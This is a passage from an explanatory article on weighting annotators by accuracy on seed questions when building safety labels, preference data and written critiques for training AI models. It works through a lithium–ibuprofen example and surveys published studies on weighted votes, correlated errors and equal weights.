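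The discrete version has seen little use, and the standard software for the Classical Model doesn't include it, as Hanea and Nane noted in their 2021 overview. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, applied it to yes-or-no questions from the same tournament, such as whether Turkey would release a jailed Kurdish leader by a given date. They had enough data for only one year and one group, whose members were the previous year's best forecasters. The group's forecasts were slightly more accurate with performance weights than with equal weights, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the test was in-sample. Weights can probably also add little when a group has already been selected for skill.

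### What a vote is worth

Most annotators only choose a label, so the organisers have to attach a probability to it. If an annotator answers 90% of seed questions correctly, the organisers can treat each of that annotator's labels as 90% likely to be correct.

The weight follows from three assumptions: each annotator is equally accurate on both classes, annotators make their mistakes independently, and the two classes are equally likely before anyone votes. An annotator with accuracy p votes "unsafe" with probability p if the reply is unsafe, and with probability 1 − p if it is safe. The vote therefore multiplies the odds that the reply is unsafe by p/(1 − p). Independent votes multiply the odds one after another, so their logarithms add up. Each annotator's weight is

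w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The organisers add the weights of everyone who voted "unsafe", subtract the weights of everyone who voted "safe", and choose "unsafe" if the result is positive. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts that Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other label.

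Suppose the specialist in the lithium example is right 90% of the time and each generalist 60%. The specialist's weight is ln 9, or 2.20. Each generalist's weight is ln 1.5, or 0.41, which makes 1.22 for the three. The specialist wins by 0.98, and converting this back from log-odds gives the probability that the reply is unsafe:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.98)) = 73%

The label depends on the weighting formula as well as the accuracies. If the organisers used the accuracies as weights, the specialist would have a weight of 0.9 and the generalists a combined weight of 1.8, so the label would be "safe". With log-odds weights, it takes six such generalists to outvote the specialist. Log-odds weights also rise steeply as accuracy approaches 100%, so an annotator who is right 99% of the time has more than twice the weight of one who is right 90% of the time.

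The 73% differs from the specialist's share of the total weight, which is 64%. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) proves that the full probability calculation, which it calls the Bayesian vote, is perfectly calibrated. For shares of a weighted vote, it proves only that they come close to calibration in a large crowd whose average accuracy on every class is nearly perfect, a condition few annotation projects meet.

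Adding log-odds also differs from the Classical Model, which averages people's probabilities. The average probability for a label can't exceed the highest probability anyone gave it. If two annotators are each 90% reliable and agree, averaging gives 90%, while adding log-odds gives 99%. The 99% figure is right if they reached their answers separately, but far too high if they relied on the same textbook.

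The result also depends on the assumption that the classes are equally likely. If only 10% of similar replies are unsafe, the organisers have to start from ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, instead of zero. This exactly cancels the specialist's vote, and the probability of "unsafe" falls from 73% to 23%.

### Estimating accuracy from a few seeds

Organisers never know an annotator's true accuracy, so they have to estimate it. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, standard frequentist statistics then offers no single best rule. Using the raw seed score as the estimate can go badly wrong, because an annotator who gets ten out of ten would have infinite weight and overrule everyone else on every case.

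A simple remedy is to add one right answer and one wrong answer to everybody's record. If an annotator gets k of n seeds right, the estimated accuracy is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the average one would expect after seeing the record, if every accuracy from 0 to 100% had seemed equally plausible beforehand.

With ten seeds, a specialist who gets nine right has an estimated accuracy of 83% and a weight of 1.61. Generalists who get six right each have an estimated accuracy of 58% and a weight of 0.34, for a combined weight of 1.01. The specialist still outweighs them, but the probability of "unsafe" is about 65% instead of 73%. It would be 68% if the panel had answered 20 seeds in the same proportions. One more mistake by the specialist on the ten-seed test would lower the probability from 65% to 52%, so luck on the seeds matters a good deal.

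### When errors depend on the class

The base-rate problem affects votes as well as probabilities, because an annotator who contributes nothing can still have high overall accuracy. If 90% of the seeds are safe replies, an annotator who always clicks "safe" gets 90% of them right and receives the same weight as the specialist.

The solution is a confusion matrix, which records how often an annotator gives each label when the true class is safe and when it is unsafe. If half the seeds are safe and half are unsafe, the generalists' 60% accuracy might break down like this.

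| True class | Generalist votes "safe" | Generalist votes "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 10% |
| Unsafe | 70% | 30% |

These generalists approve most replies, so their approval is weak evidence that a reply is safe. A "safe" vote from one of them is only 1.29 times (0.9/0.7) as likely for a safe reply as for an unsafe one, so its weight is 0.25. An "unsafe" vote is three times as likely for an unsafe reply as for a safe one, so its weight is 1.10. If the specialist is still 90% accurate on both classes, the probability that the lithium reply is unsafe rises to 81%. The annotator who always clicks "safe" is equally likely to do so for either class, so the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero.

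The same method works with more than two labels. For each possible true label, the organisers start with the logarithm of its base rate. They then add, for each annotator, the logarithm of the probability that this annotator would give the observed answer if that label were true. They choose the label with the highest total. More labels require more seeds, because the organisers must estimate more error rates for each annotator. With five labels there are 20 separate rates per annotator, and the rarest labels, which are often the most important, have the fewest seeds.

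*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six independent judges and found that weights of this kind clearly beat a majority vote when the judges differed in quality. When all the judges were strong, the weighted vote came close to the highest possible accuracy. The study estimated the error rates without seeds, but unequal weights should help at least as much when the rates are known.

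### When annotators make the same mistakes

The calculation's largest weakness is probably that it assumes annotators make mistakes independently. The three generalists may all have missed the lithium interaction because they had similar training, in which case adding their weights counts one gap in that training as three separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose the generalists give one shared judgment half the time and judge independently otherwise, with each still right 60% of the time. All three then vote "safe" with probability 0.408 if the reply is safe and 0.232 if it isn't. The ratio is 1.76, compared with 3.38 for independent votes. The probability that the specialist is right rises from 73% to 84%, close to the 86% it would be if the generalists always shared a judgment. Specialists' judgments could also be correlated, and treating several of them as independent could make the probability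 assigned to their shared answer far too high.

Individual weights can't correct for errors that annotators share, because they depend only on how often each person is wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this with nine AI judges, whose votes were worth about two independent ones. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on questions with known answers raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% on one dataset and left it unchanged on three others. No stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The judges were models, not people, and the test used raw accuracy instead of log-odds weights, but no set of positive weights can recover an answer that nobody on the panel gave.

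The organisers can at least detect the overlap by checking whether the generalists fail the same seed questions. They could then count the three generalists as one voter, or as something between one and three. Measuring the overlap accurately would take more seed questions than measuring each person's accuracy, because it depends on the fairly rare cases in which two people are both wrong.

### Preference comparisons

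Choosing the better of two replies is also a vote between two options, so the organisers can apply log-odds weights directly. The seeds are then pairs in which one reply is known to be better. For instance, one reply might tell a person who takes lithium that ibuprofen is fine, while the other suggests asking a pharmacist first.

The developer can also leave the votes separate and build each annotator's reliability into the preference model. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two versions. Both start from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which σ(Δ) is the chance that someone prefers reply A when its score is Δ points higher than reply B's. The first adds a chance that the annotator reports the opposite answer:

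P(A preferred to B) = q σ(Δ) + (1 − q) σ(−Δ)

Here q is the probability that the annotator reports the answer the scores imply. When A scores 2 points higher, A's share of choices falls from 88% in the ordinary model to 80% for an annotator with q = 0.9 and 58% for one with q = 0.6. At q = 0.5 the share is 50% whatever the gap in scores, so the reward model learns nothing from that person's choices.

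The second version multiplies the gap by a trust parameter α:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(αΔ)

An α of 1 gives the ordinary model, an α of 0 gives random choices, and a negative α describes an annotator who tends to pick the worse reply.

The two versions imply different kinds of mistake. With the trust parameter, anyone whose α is above zero will nearly always choose correctly if the gap is large enough. That suits careless readers, who may miss a small difference but notice a terrible reply. With the first version, an annotator with q = 0.6 is wrong about 40% of the time even when one reply is far worse. This fits the lithium case better, because someone who doesn't know the pharmacology may miss even a serious harm.

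Most methods of this kind estimate q or α from the comparisons themselves, but seeds could supply the value in advance. When a seed pair has an obvious gap in quality, σ(Δ) is close to 1, so the share of correct answers is close to q. On closer pairs, the share is lower than q. For example, an annotator with q = 0.9 gets only 80% right when the gap is 2 points. Seed results could also serve as a starting estimate that ordinary comparisons then refine. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines the Bradley–Terry model with a Bayesian treatment of rater quality, which makes its framework suitable for this.

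*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) cites work by Qian and colleagues in which ignoring differences between judges biased the estimates and made their confidence intervals too narrow.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* models annotators' knowledge explicitly. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula to reflect how closely an annotator's choices should match their true preferences, given gaps in knowledge and errors of judgment. In a test where annotators were likely to choose badly, the resulting preference models valued factual accuracy more than existing methods did. Expertise weighting should have this effect if it works, because people with gaps in their knowledge may otherwise reward replies for being long or agreeable.

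One q per person is still crude, because accuracy varies by subject. The pharmacologist may deserve 0.9 on drug interactions and 0.6 on tenancy law, and a general-purpose chatbot handles questions about both. A separate q for each subject would be more accurate, but each would need its own seeds.

### Putting the result into training

The organisers can store the combined answer in several ways. A hard label keeps only the winning class, coded as 1 for "unsafe" or 0 for "safe". *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes hard labels produced by majority vote as the most common approach in traditional machine learning. A soft label keeps the probability, such as 0.73. The developer can also keep the hard label and give the example a loss weight, which controls how strongly the example affects training.

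A classifier usually learns by reducing a quantity called cross-entropy loss. If y is the stored label and m is the classifier's own probability of "unsafe", the loss is

−y ln m − (1 − y) ln(1 − m)

| Stored form | Example | What training pushes the classifier towards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | y = 1 | 100% "unsafe" |
| Soft label | y = 0.73 | 73% "unsafe" |
| Hard label with a loss weight | y = 1, loss × 0.5 | 100% "unsafe", but half as strongly |

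A loss weight therefore only makes the example easier for conflicting examples to override. It doesn't mark the answer as uncertain, so a developer who wants the classifier's prediction for the lithium reply to reflect doubt needs a soft label.

Some developers may prefer to store every annotator's vote and weight its loss by that person's log-odds weight. This gives a different result from a soft label, although the two methods look equivalent. The loss is lowest when the classifier's probability matches the specialist's share of the weight, so training pushes that probability towards 64% instead of 73%.

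For a reward model, the developer replaces m with σ(Δ), the predicted chance that people prefer one reply. The loss is then lowest when

Δ = ln(y / (1 − y))

A soft label of 73% gives a gap of 0.98, exactly the specialist's winning margin in log-odds. But a gap of 0.98 means that one reply is somewhat better, whereas the panel is uncertain whether the warning matters a great deal or not at all. The preference model with a separate q avoids confusing the two because it keeps the annotator's reliability apart from the quality of the reply.

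### Pass marks and running scores

Organisers can also use seeds as an entrance test, which effectively gives every annotator a weight of one or zero. NVIDIA used similar all-or-nothing rules for its preference dataset, described earlier, but based them on credentials and agreement instead of seeds.

A pass mark is easy to explain and apply, but the label can depend on where it is set. At 50%, everyone on the lithium panel qualifies and the majority label is "safe", but at 70% only the specialist qualifies and the label is "unsafe". The organisers would then treat that label as 90% reliable, when the three discarded votes should have lowered the figure to 73%.

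Other projects adjust weights as the work goes on. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a system that sorts product names from shop receipts for price statistics. Annotators each start with a weight of 1 and vote to confirm or reject a proposed category. The label with the larger total weight wins. Everyone who voted for it then gains 0.1, up to 2, and everyone who voted against it loses 0.1, down to 0.

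Because the system has no seed questions to check the weights against, they measure agreement with the group. In the lithium case, the generalists would outvote the specialist three to one, and the system would then lower the specialist's weight for disagreeing, even though the specialist was right. If the generalists kept making the same mistake, the specialist's weight would eventually reach zero.

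The rule also fails to separate good annotators from mediocre ones. Someone who agrees with the group 60% of the time gains 0.02 per item on average and reaches the maximum after about 50 items. Someone who agrees 90% of the time reaches it sooner, but both end up with a weight of about 2.

Beskorovainyi tested the rule on 1,500 simulated items with 12 simulated annotators: five experts, five mediocre workers and two who were right half the time or less. With three votes per item, the weighted vote recovered as many correct labels as a simple majority vote. With seven votes, it was about two percentage points better because the group was right often enough for the worst annotators to lose weight. The typical expert and the typical mediocre annotator finished with the same weight in every version. A method that estimated each annotator's error rates from the pattern of answers beat the majority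 vote by six to seven percentage points.

Beskorovainyi concludes that the rule is defensible for auditing but not statistically, and recommends either that kind of estimate or a log-odds weight. The log-odds weight would keep good and mediocre annotators from getting equal weight, but it would still reward conformity unless the organisers scored annotators on seed questions instead.

The choice of rule also affected the classifiers that Beskorovainyi trained on the labels. The best classifier scored 0.997 out of 1 when trained on perfect labels. With three votes per item, it scored 0.956 under both the majority vote and the running weights, and 0.973 under the error-rate method. The choice of rule made a difference of at most 0.01 for a weaker classifier that looked only at whole words, because the labels weren't what limited its score.

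## Performance weights for written explanations

In the lithium case, the specialist explained the "unsafe" vote by writing that ibuprofen can raise blood lithium levels. Suppose the three generalists also explained their votes, two writing that a normal dose is harmless for a few days and the third that food protects the stomach. Developers who train models to write critiques need explanations like these, but weights for votes don't determine which ones to use.

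Ratings of 2 and 4 out of 5 average to 3, which is also a possible rating, but written explanations such as "ibuprofen raises lithium levels" and "a normal dose is harmless" have no midpoint. None of the four annotators wrote a blend such as "ibuprofen is fairly safe with lithium", and it loses the one fact that made the specialist's note useful.

Explanations can also differ without conflicting. The remark about food is true but has nothing to do with lithium. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators described what toxic Reddit comments implied and then reviewed one another's answers. On 47 English comments, all three initially gave identical answers 34% to 82% of the time, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and accepted different answers that were all correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. The sample is small, but it suggests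 that organisers should check whether two explanations conflict before choosing between them.

### Selecting, sampling and weighting

Three ways of combining explanations keep each text intact. All three are adapted from the methods for labels, and none comes from a published test.

The simplest way to apply performance weights to written explanations is to keep the one from the annotator with the highest weight. The organisers should settle the label first, then choose among the explanations that support it. Otherwise, if six generalists outvoted the specialist, the training data would pair the label "safe" with the specialist's warning about lithium. This method gives clean text but discards anything useful the other annotators wrote.

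A similar method has been used without seed-based weights. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators wrote out the unstated reasoning in tweets, and validators then either picked the soundest version or wrote their own from the existing ones. The validators agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with one another, which is unsurprising because the validators were choosing among the annotators' own answers.

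A second option is to sample explanations in proportion to each annotator's weight. The specialist holds 64% of the log-odds weight and each generalist about 12%, so over many similar cases roughly a third of the explanations would support a "safe" verdict. That is too many, because the votes imply only a 27% chance that the reply is safe. The organisers can fix this by drawing the verdict first, with a 73% probability of "unsafe", and then drawing an explanation that supports it.

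The third option is to keep every explanation and weight each one in the training loss. A language model learns to write by predicting each word from the words before it. If annotator a has weight wₐ, and the weights add up to 1, the loss is

L = −Σₐ wₐ Σₜ ln P(word t of a's explanation | the words before it)

The weighted loss is lowest when the model produces each explanation with a probability equal to its weight, so the method aims at the same result as sampling. It depends less on chance than sampling does but takes more computing. Dividing each explanation's loss by its number of words can distort the weighting, because a 10-word note then counts five times as much as a 50-word note of the same weight.

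With either sampling or loss weighting, the model learns to warn about lithium in some responses and reassure the user in others, instead of learning a compromise. Alternating between the two answers is a poor way to express doubt about poisoning.

### Splitting explanations into claims

A fourth option is to break the explanations into claims that annotators can check, and to work out a probability for each. This option is also hypothetical, although researchers have tried designs that resemble parts of it.

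The organisers first list the claims on which the verdict depends. They then ask every annotator about every claim, because an annotator who leaves a claim out of an explanation doesn't necessarily reject it. A generalist who never mentioned lithium, for example, may have known about the interaction and thought it trivial. Finally, the organisers weight each answer by the annotator's accuracy on seed questions about that kind of claim.

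Suppose the specialist is right 90% of the time about pharmacology but only 60% of the time about how to apply the labelling instructions, and the generalists are right 60% of the time about both. The answers below are invented, and the results assume that each claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone answers.

| Claim | Specialist | Generalists | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
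| 1. Ibuprofen can raise blood lithium | Yes | One yes, two no | 9 × 1.5 / 1.5² = 6 | 86% |
| 2. If so, a few days at a normal dose can be dangerous | Yes | Three no | 9 / 1.5³ = 2.67 | 73% |
| 3. If both hold, a reply without a warning counts as "unsafe" | Yes | Two yes, one no | 1.5³ / 1.5 = 2.25 | 69% |

Because claims 2 and 3 are conditional on the ones before them, the organisers can multiply the probabilities:

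0.86 × 0.73 × 0.69 = 43%

Each claim is probably true, but all three together probably aren't, even though the direct vote made the reply 73% likely to be unsafe. Much of the difference comes from the starting odds. The direct vote started from 1 in 2, while three claims at even odds give the chain only a 1 in 8 chance before anyone answers. If each claim starts at 79%, the chain also starts from about 1 in 2, and the same answers raise it to 78%. Organisers who split explanations into claims therefore need a base rate for each one, and a careless choice can reverse the label.

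The calculation has other weaknesses. It assumes that an annotator who is wrong about claim 1 is no more likely to be wrong about claim 2, which is doubtful when the same gap in training could cause both mistakes. It also covers only one reason the reply could be unsafe, and there may be others. If annotators disagree about claim 3 because they hold different values, there may be no correct answer to measure their accuracy against.

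Majority voting on claims has a related problem, which social choice theorists call the discursive dilemma. If three annotators each reject a different one of the three claims, each concludes that the reply is safe. But every claim passes by two votes to one, and together the claims imply that the reply is unsafe. The organisers must decide in advance whether the claims or the verdicts take priority.

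Claim-by-claim scoring is good at separating the parts of an explanation. The claim about the lithium interaction reaches 86% on its own, so the developer can keep it in the training text even if the verdict remains uncertain.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on judging text piece by piece, though it did not weight annotators by seed performance. Its annotators rated 541 chatbot answers to medical questions, first as a whole and then section by section. The overall ratings correlated only loosely with the share of faulty sections (−0.39). When an answer had one or two sections and every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate."

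Even with the text split into sections, individual annotators caught only 21% of the faulty ones, measured against labels that included medical experts' rulings on disputed sections. Experts confirmed many of the missed errors once another annotator or a language model had pointed to them. This favours showing generalists the specialist's claim directly instead of hoping they will think of it. However, some experts changed their verdicts after reading the comments, and Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive but wrong comment could also lead experts to change their verdicts. Even with the comments, two medical experts reviewing the same section agreed only 81% of the time.

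### Seed questions for reasons

Unlike an ordinary seed question, which needs only a correct label, a seed question for explanations also needs an answer key for the reasons, because an annotator can choose the right label for the wrong reason. For example, an annotator might correctly mark the lithium reply "unsafe" but do so because they believe ibuprofen is a sedative. Their explanation would teach a model something false.

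For the lithium reply, the key might contain:

- the verdict, "unsafe"
- the claim that a sound explanation must make, that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels
- other acceptable versions of it, such as that ibuprofen slows the removal of lithium by the kidneys
- false claims that should cost marks, such as the one about sedation

A true but irrelevant remark, like the one about food, would not affect the score. The lists of points that Li and colleagues use to train generative reward models are similar and could serve as a template. Annotators should write their explanations before they see any list of claims, since recognising the lithium interaction is much easier than thinking of it.

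Seed questions that ask for a reason as well as a verdict should separate experts from lucky guessers with fewer questions. Someone who flips a coin gets at least eight of ten verdicts right about 5% of the time, but will almost never name the right reason, such as a specific drug interaction. The organisers can then keep two scores for each annotator, using verdict accuracy to weight votes and reason accuracy to weight explanations. Marking takes more work, because somebody has to read every answer, and two markers may disagree about whether a vague sentence makes the required claim.

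Asking annotators to highlight the decisive words would be cheaper, but it probably reveals too little. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined social media posts that some annotators labeled hateful and others merely offensive. Annotators' highlighting overlapped about as much when they chose different labels (0.586, where 1 means identical highlighting) as when they chose the same one (0.568). People can highlight the same words and draw opposite conclusions, in which case an answer key made of highlighted words would give both sides full marks.

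### Letting annotators judge one another's explanations

Annotators can also check explanations without an answer key. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence made the other true, made it false or did neither. They wrote 1,933 one-sentence explanations of their labels. At least a month later, each annotator read all the explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

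A label counted as an error if every annotator who had chosen it no longer approved their own explanation. All other labels counted as legitimate variation, even when the same pair had several. For one pair, annotators judged whether a text saying that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents ruled out a price of $5. One annotator said it did, because the text mentioned cents. That annotator withdrew the explanation on rereading, although two of the other three accepted it.

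Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only the explanations that the annotators who wrote them approved. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators approved. Some of the rise to 0.69 is automatic, because removing unpopular answers leaves more agreement among the rest. Annotators did not approve 221 of their own explanations, about 11%. The study can't separate the effect of reading other people's reasons from the effect of a second look, because every annotator had both.

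If the generalists on the lithium panel learn about the interaction from the specialist's note, they may withdraw their own explanations, and the panel will correct itself without any weights. If they don't believe the note, an equal-weight peer vote will reject the specialist's explanation three to one. Organisers could give the specialist's judgments more weight in the second round, but combining weights with a peer vote would be a different method.

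Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested which signals best predicted the errors that annotators recognised in their own work. They scored each signal by average precision, which is higher when the real errors are ranked nearer the top.

| Signal | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| GPT-4's judgments of the explanations | 31.3 |
| Label counts from 100 crowd workers | 32.5 |
| Label counts from the four annotators | 40.8 |
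| The other annotators' judgments of the explanations | 46.5 |

*VariErr NLI* infers that a few trained annotators can detect errors better than a large crowd. That may be true, but the comparison favours the small group because the group's own later judgments defined what counted as an error. The method also can't catch a mistake that the annotator still believes. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the four annotators used the labels in different proportions, so some of the remaining variation may reflect personal habits.

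A follow-up, *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), used language models both to write and to judge the explanations. When the models judged explanations one at a time, most approved nearly all of them, with average scores of 0.8 or more out of 1. Scores fell when the models saw competing explanations together, which is a reason to show human judges the alternatives too. Removing the errors the models found improved later training more than removing the errors people found. But *EVADE* measured success by how well the trained model matched the spread of labels from 100 crowd workers, so a model that reproduced a mistake common among generalists would score well.

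### Rescaling ratings and rewriting instructions

Explanations can also improve labels without being used as training text. A 2023 method uses them to adjust ratings. Two annotators may both give a reply 4 out of 5, one because it is a little wordy and the other because it leaves out a warning. A language model receives each rating with its explanation and a scoring rubric, then produces a new score. In a test on answers to questions about documents, the new scores were closer than the original ratings to those that people gave with the same rubric, and agreement between annotators stayed about the same.

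The organisers can write or change the rubric after the annotators have finished, so they could add a penalty for missed drug interactions and rescore old work. But rescaling can't add knowledge that an explanation lacks. If a generalist never mentions lithium, for example, the model has nothing to adjust. Later work used language models for more of the process, first to judge explanations, as in *EVADE*, and then to rewrite the annotators' instructions.

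He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested the rewriting on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook, which defines the labels and explains when to use them. The researchers had six language models apply the codebook's earliest version to 6,595 remarks by tutors, then chose 120 remarks on which the models disagreed. Each expert labelled 60 of these and explained every choice, without seeing the models' answers. Another model then used the labels and explanations to rewrite the codebook.

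To compare codebooks, He and colleagues had the six models label 4,032 other remarks and checked the combined answers against labels the two experts had agreed on.

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% |
| A model's revision with no expert input | 53.1% |
| A model's revision that experts partly checked and edited | 53.7% |
| Revision from experts' answers to a model's questions | 60.5% |
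| Revision from experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% |
| The experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

Each expert spent about 2.8 hours labelling and explaining, and estimated having spent about 300 hours on the original project. The shorter task can't be treated as a substitute for the project, because the experts did it afterwards and already knew the material. No version used the experts' labels without their reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. It also covers only one project and two experts, whose own judgments supplied the correct answers.

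This approach avoids averaging text because each explanation becomes part of a general rule. The specialist's note might become an instruction to mark a reply "unsafe" if it recommends a painkiller without considering the person's other medicines. Even annotators who had never heard of the lithium interaction could then apply the rule to thousands of replies. A mistaken explanation would affect just as many replies, so seed questions that test annotators' reasons could help organisers choose who writes the explanations.

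Choosing one good expert may not be enough, because experts also tend to disagree on the cases where models disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed on 93% of the texts where models mostly agreed, but on only 60% of those where models disagreed. In the tutoring study, only one expert explained each disputed remark, so the rewritten codebook could have turned one person's reading of a borderline case into a rule for everyone. If both experts had explained a sample of the same cases, their explanations would have shown how often that happened.

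## The case for equal weights

Performance weights help only if organisers can tell which experts deserve more weight. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubt that anyone can. Their argument is that nobody has a reliable and valid measure of what experts know about their subject, as opposed to their skill at something else, such as stating percentiles. This argument applies even if some experts are better than others.

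Without such a measure, Bolger and Rowe expect no significant benefit from unequal weights. They mainly criticize the Classical Model, but they also object to any weights that outsiders impose on a group. According to Hanea and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe would rather have the experts talk to one another.

Cooke (2015), in a reply also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objected that Bolger and Rowe had ignored a large public record of how experts perform. They answered that only experiments could show whether unequal weights are useful. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shared some of Bolger and Rowe's reservations about seed questions but rejected their view that policymakers need a single representation of an uncertain quantity.

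Part of this dispute needs no new data, because simple arithmetic shows how much luck a short test contains.

### Luck in a short test

Suppose an annotator's true accuracy is p, meaning the share of all possible seeds that the annotator would get right. On a test with n seeds, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If an annotator's true accuracy is 80%, their score on ten seed questions typically differs from it by about 13 percentage points, so seven right and nine right are both ordinary results.

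Suppose a second annotator has a true accuracy of 70%. On ten seeds, the better annotator scores higher only about 60% of the time. They tie 18% of the time, and the worse annotator scores higher 22% of the time. Organisers who gave more weight to the higher scorer would favour the worse annotator in about one test in five.

A common standard for telling two people apart is a gap of two standard errors. For true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected gap reaches that size when each person answers this many seeds:

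n = 4 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True accuracies | Seeds needed per person |
|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 15 |
| 90% and 70% | 30 |
| 80% and 70% | about 150 |
| 80% and 75% | about 560 |

With 150 seeds, the 80% annotator outscores the 70% annotator about 98% of the time, but the gap between their scores is smaller than two standard errors in about half of tests.

The first row supports weighting by expertise. In the lithium example, the specialist is 90% accurate and the generalists are 60% accurate, and 15 seed questions are enough to tell them apart. Cooke's defence of short tests relies on differences this large being common.

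### When noisy weights do harm

Equal weights work without the organisers having to know who is best, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If four people estimate a quantity and their errors are independent and similar in size, the error of their average is typically half as large as one person's. Similarly, a majority vote of three independent annotators who are each right 70% of the time is right 78% of the time, rising to 84% with five such annotators and 90% with nine.

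Weights based on only a few seeds can make a panel less accurate. Suppose three annotators all have a true accuracy of 75%, but one happens to get nine of ten seeds right and the others get seven each. With the log-odds weights described earlier, including the correction for short tests, the first annotator has a weight of 1.61 and the other two have a combined weight of 1.39. The first annotator therefore decides every case alone, and the panel's accuracy falls from 84% with equal weights to 75%. On a panel like this, about half of all ten-seed tests give one person enough weight to overrule the other two.

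The next table gives the accuracy of three-person panels with independent errors, averaged over all possible results of a ten-seed test. Ideal weights are those the organisers would use if they knew everyone's true accuracy.

| True accuracies | Equal weights | Weights from ten seeds | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75%, 75% | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| 80%, 70%, 70% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 79% | 87% | 90% |

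In the second row, even perfect knowledge of the annotators' accuracy would not improve the labels, because two 70% annotators who agree should outvote one 80% annotator. The organisers could use 150 seeds per person to find out who is best and still end up with the same labels as a majority vote. In the third row, the annotators differ so much in accuracy that even noisy weights recover most of the possible gain.

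Cooke argues that equal weighting assumes the differences between experts are just noise, an assumption he rejects based on evidence from real panels. The second row shows that his claim is too strong, because equal weights can be the best choice even when the differences are real, if they are small. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) starts from the opposite position, that groups seldom recognise expertise fully, and still finds that unequal weights do better in a wide range of conditions.

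However, equal weights do not correct errors that annotators share. If independent generalists each have only a 40% chance of judging a lithium question correctly, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate. It is right 35% of the time with three generalists and 27% of the time with nine.

### Seed questions or more target cases?

Every seed takes time that an annotator could spend on a target case. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best number of seeds, k, when each worker answers a fixed total of ℓ questions. The answers in their study are numbers, such as prices, rather than class labels.

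In their simplest model, each worker has a constant bias, such as always guessing too low, plus random noise. The organisers estimate the bias from the seeds and subtract it from the worker's other answers. The expected squared error for a target case is

(σ² / r)(1 + 1/k)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and r is the number of workers who answer each target case. Adding seeds improves the estimates of the biases, which makes the second factor smaller. But because the total amount of work is fixed, it also reduces r, which makes the first factor larger.

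The best number of seeds is close to the square root of ℓ, the number of questions each annotator answers. If each answers 100 questions, the best number is nine. Using one seed or 50 would increase the squared error by about two thirds, but using five or 20 would increase it by less than 10%.

Performance weighting is more like a second version of the model, in which workers have no bias but some are noisier than others. The best number of seeds is then about 12 out of 100 questions, or 15 if workers differ in both bias and noise. These results are approximations for large projects. In each version, seeds displace target answers, and the remaining uncertainty about the workers does about as much damage as losing the same number again. With 12 seeds, 100 questions are therefore only about as useful as 76 target answers from workers whose reliability is already known.

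This partly supports both sides. A small share of seeds is worth including, and the best share shrinks as the job gets longer. But in the second version, 150 seeds is the best number only for someone who answers about 11,500 questions. The test length that most improves the answers is usually much too short to separate people of similar ability.

Liu and colleagues also tested the simple model on two real datasets. In one, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and all tended to guess too low. Correcting for bias worked much better than weighting people by how noisy they were. Equal weights would have left the shared bias in place, so seeds can be valuable even when they don't produce useful weights. In the other dataset, 386 people predicted the results of 245 American football games. They had no common bias but differed in noise, and weighting worked better than bias correction.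 The model with both adjustments did best when people answered many questions, but not always when they answered few, because it could then fit chance patterns.

Organisers can use fewer seeds if they also learn about workers from their answers to the target cases. The best number of seeds is then roughly the number of questions per worker divided by the square root of the number of target cases. With 100 questions per worker and 400 target cases, that is five seeds. This depends on modelling the workers correctly. When Liu and colleagues simulated workers with biases but analysed the answers as if there were none, the combined method needed almost half of all questions to be seeds and still did worse than scoring workers on seeds alone.

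### Small panels

The number of people who label each case also matters. In *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation*, Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) simulated 288 datasets with different tasks, panel sizes and mixes of skill. Their weighted method estimated each annotator's reliability from the pattern of answers, without seeds. These are the average scores, out of 1, for tasks with two possible labels.

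| Annotators' skill | Fewer than five per item: equal | Fewer than five per item: weighted | Five or more per item: equal | Five or more per item: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
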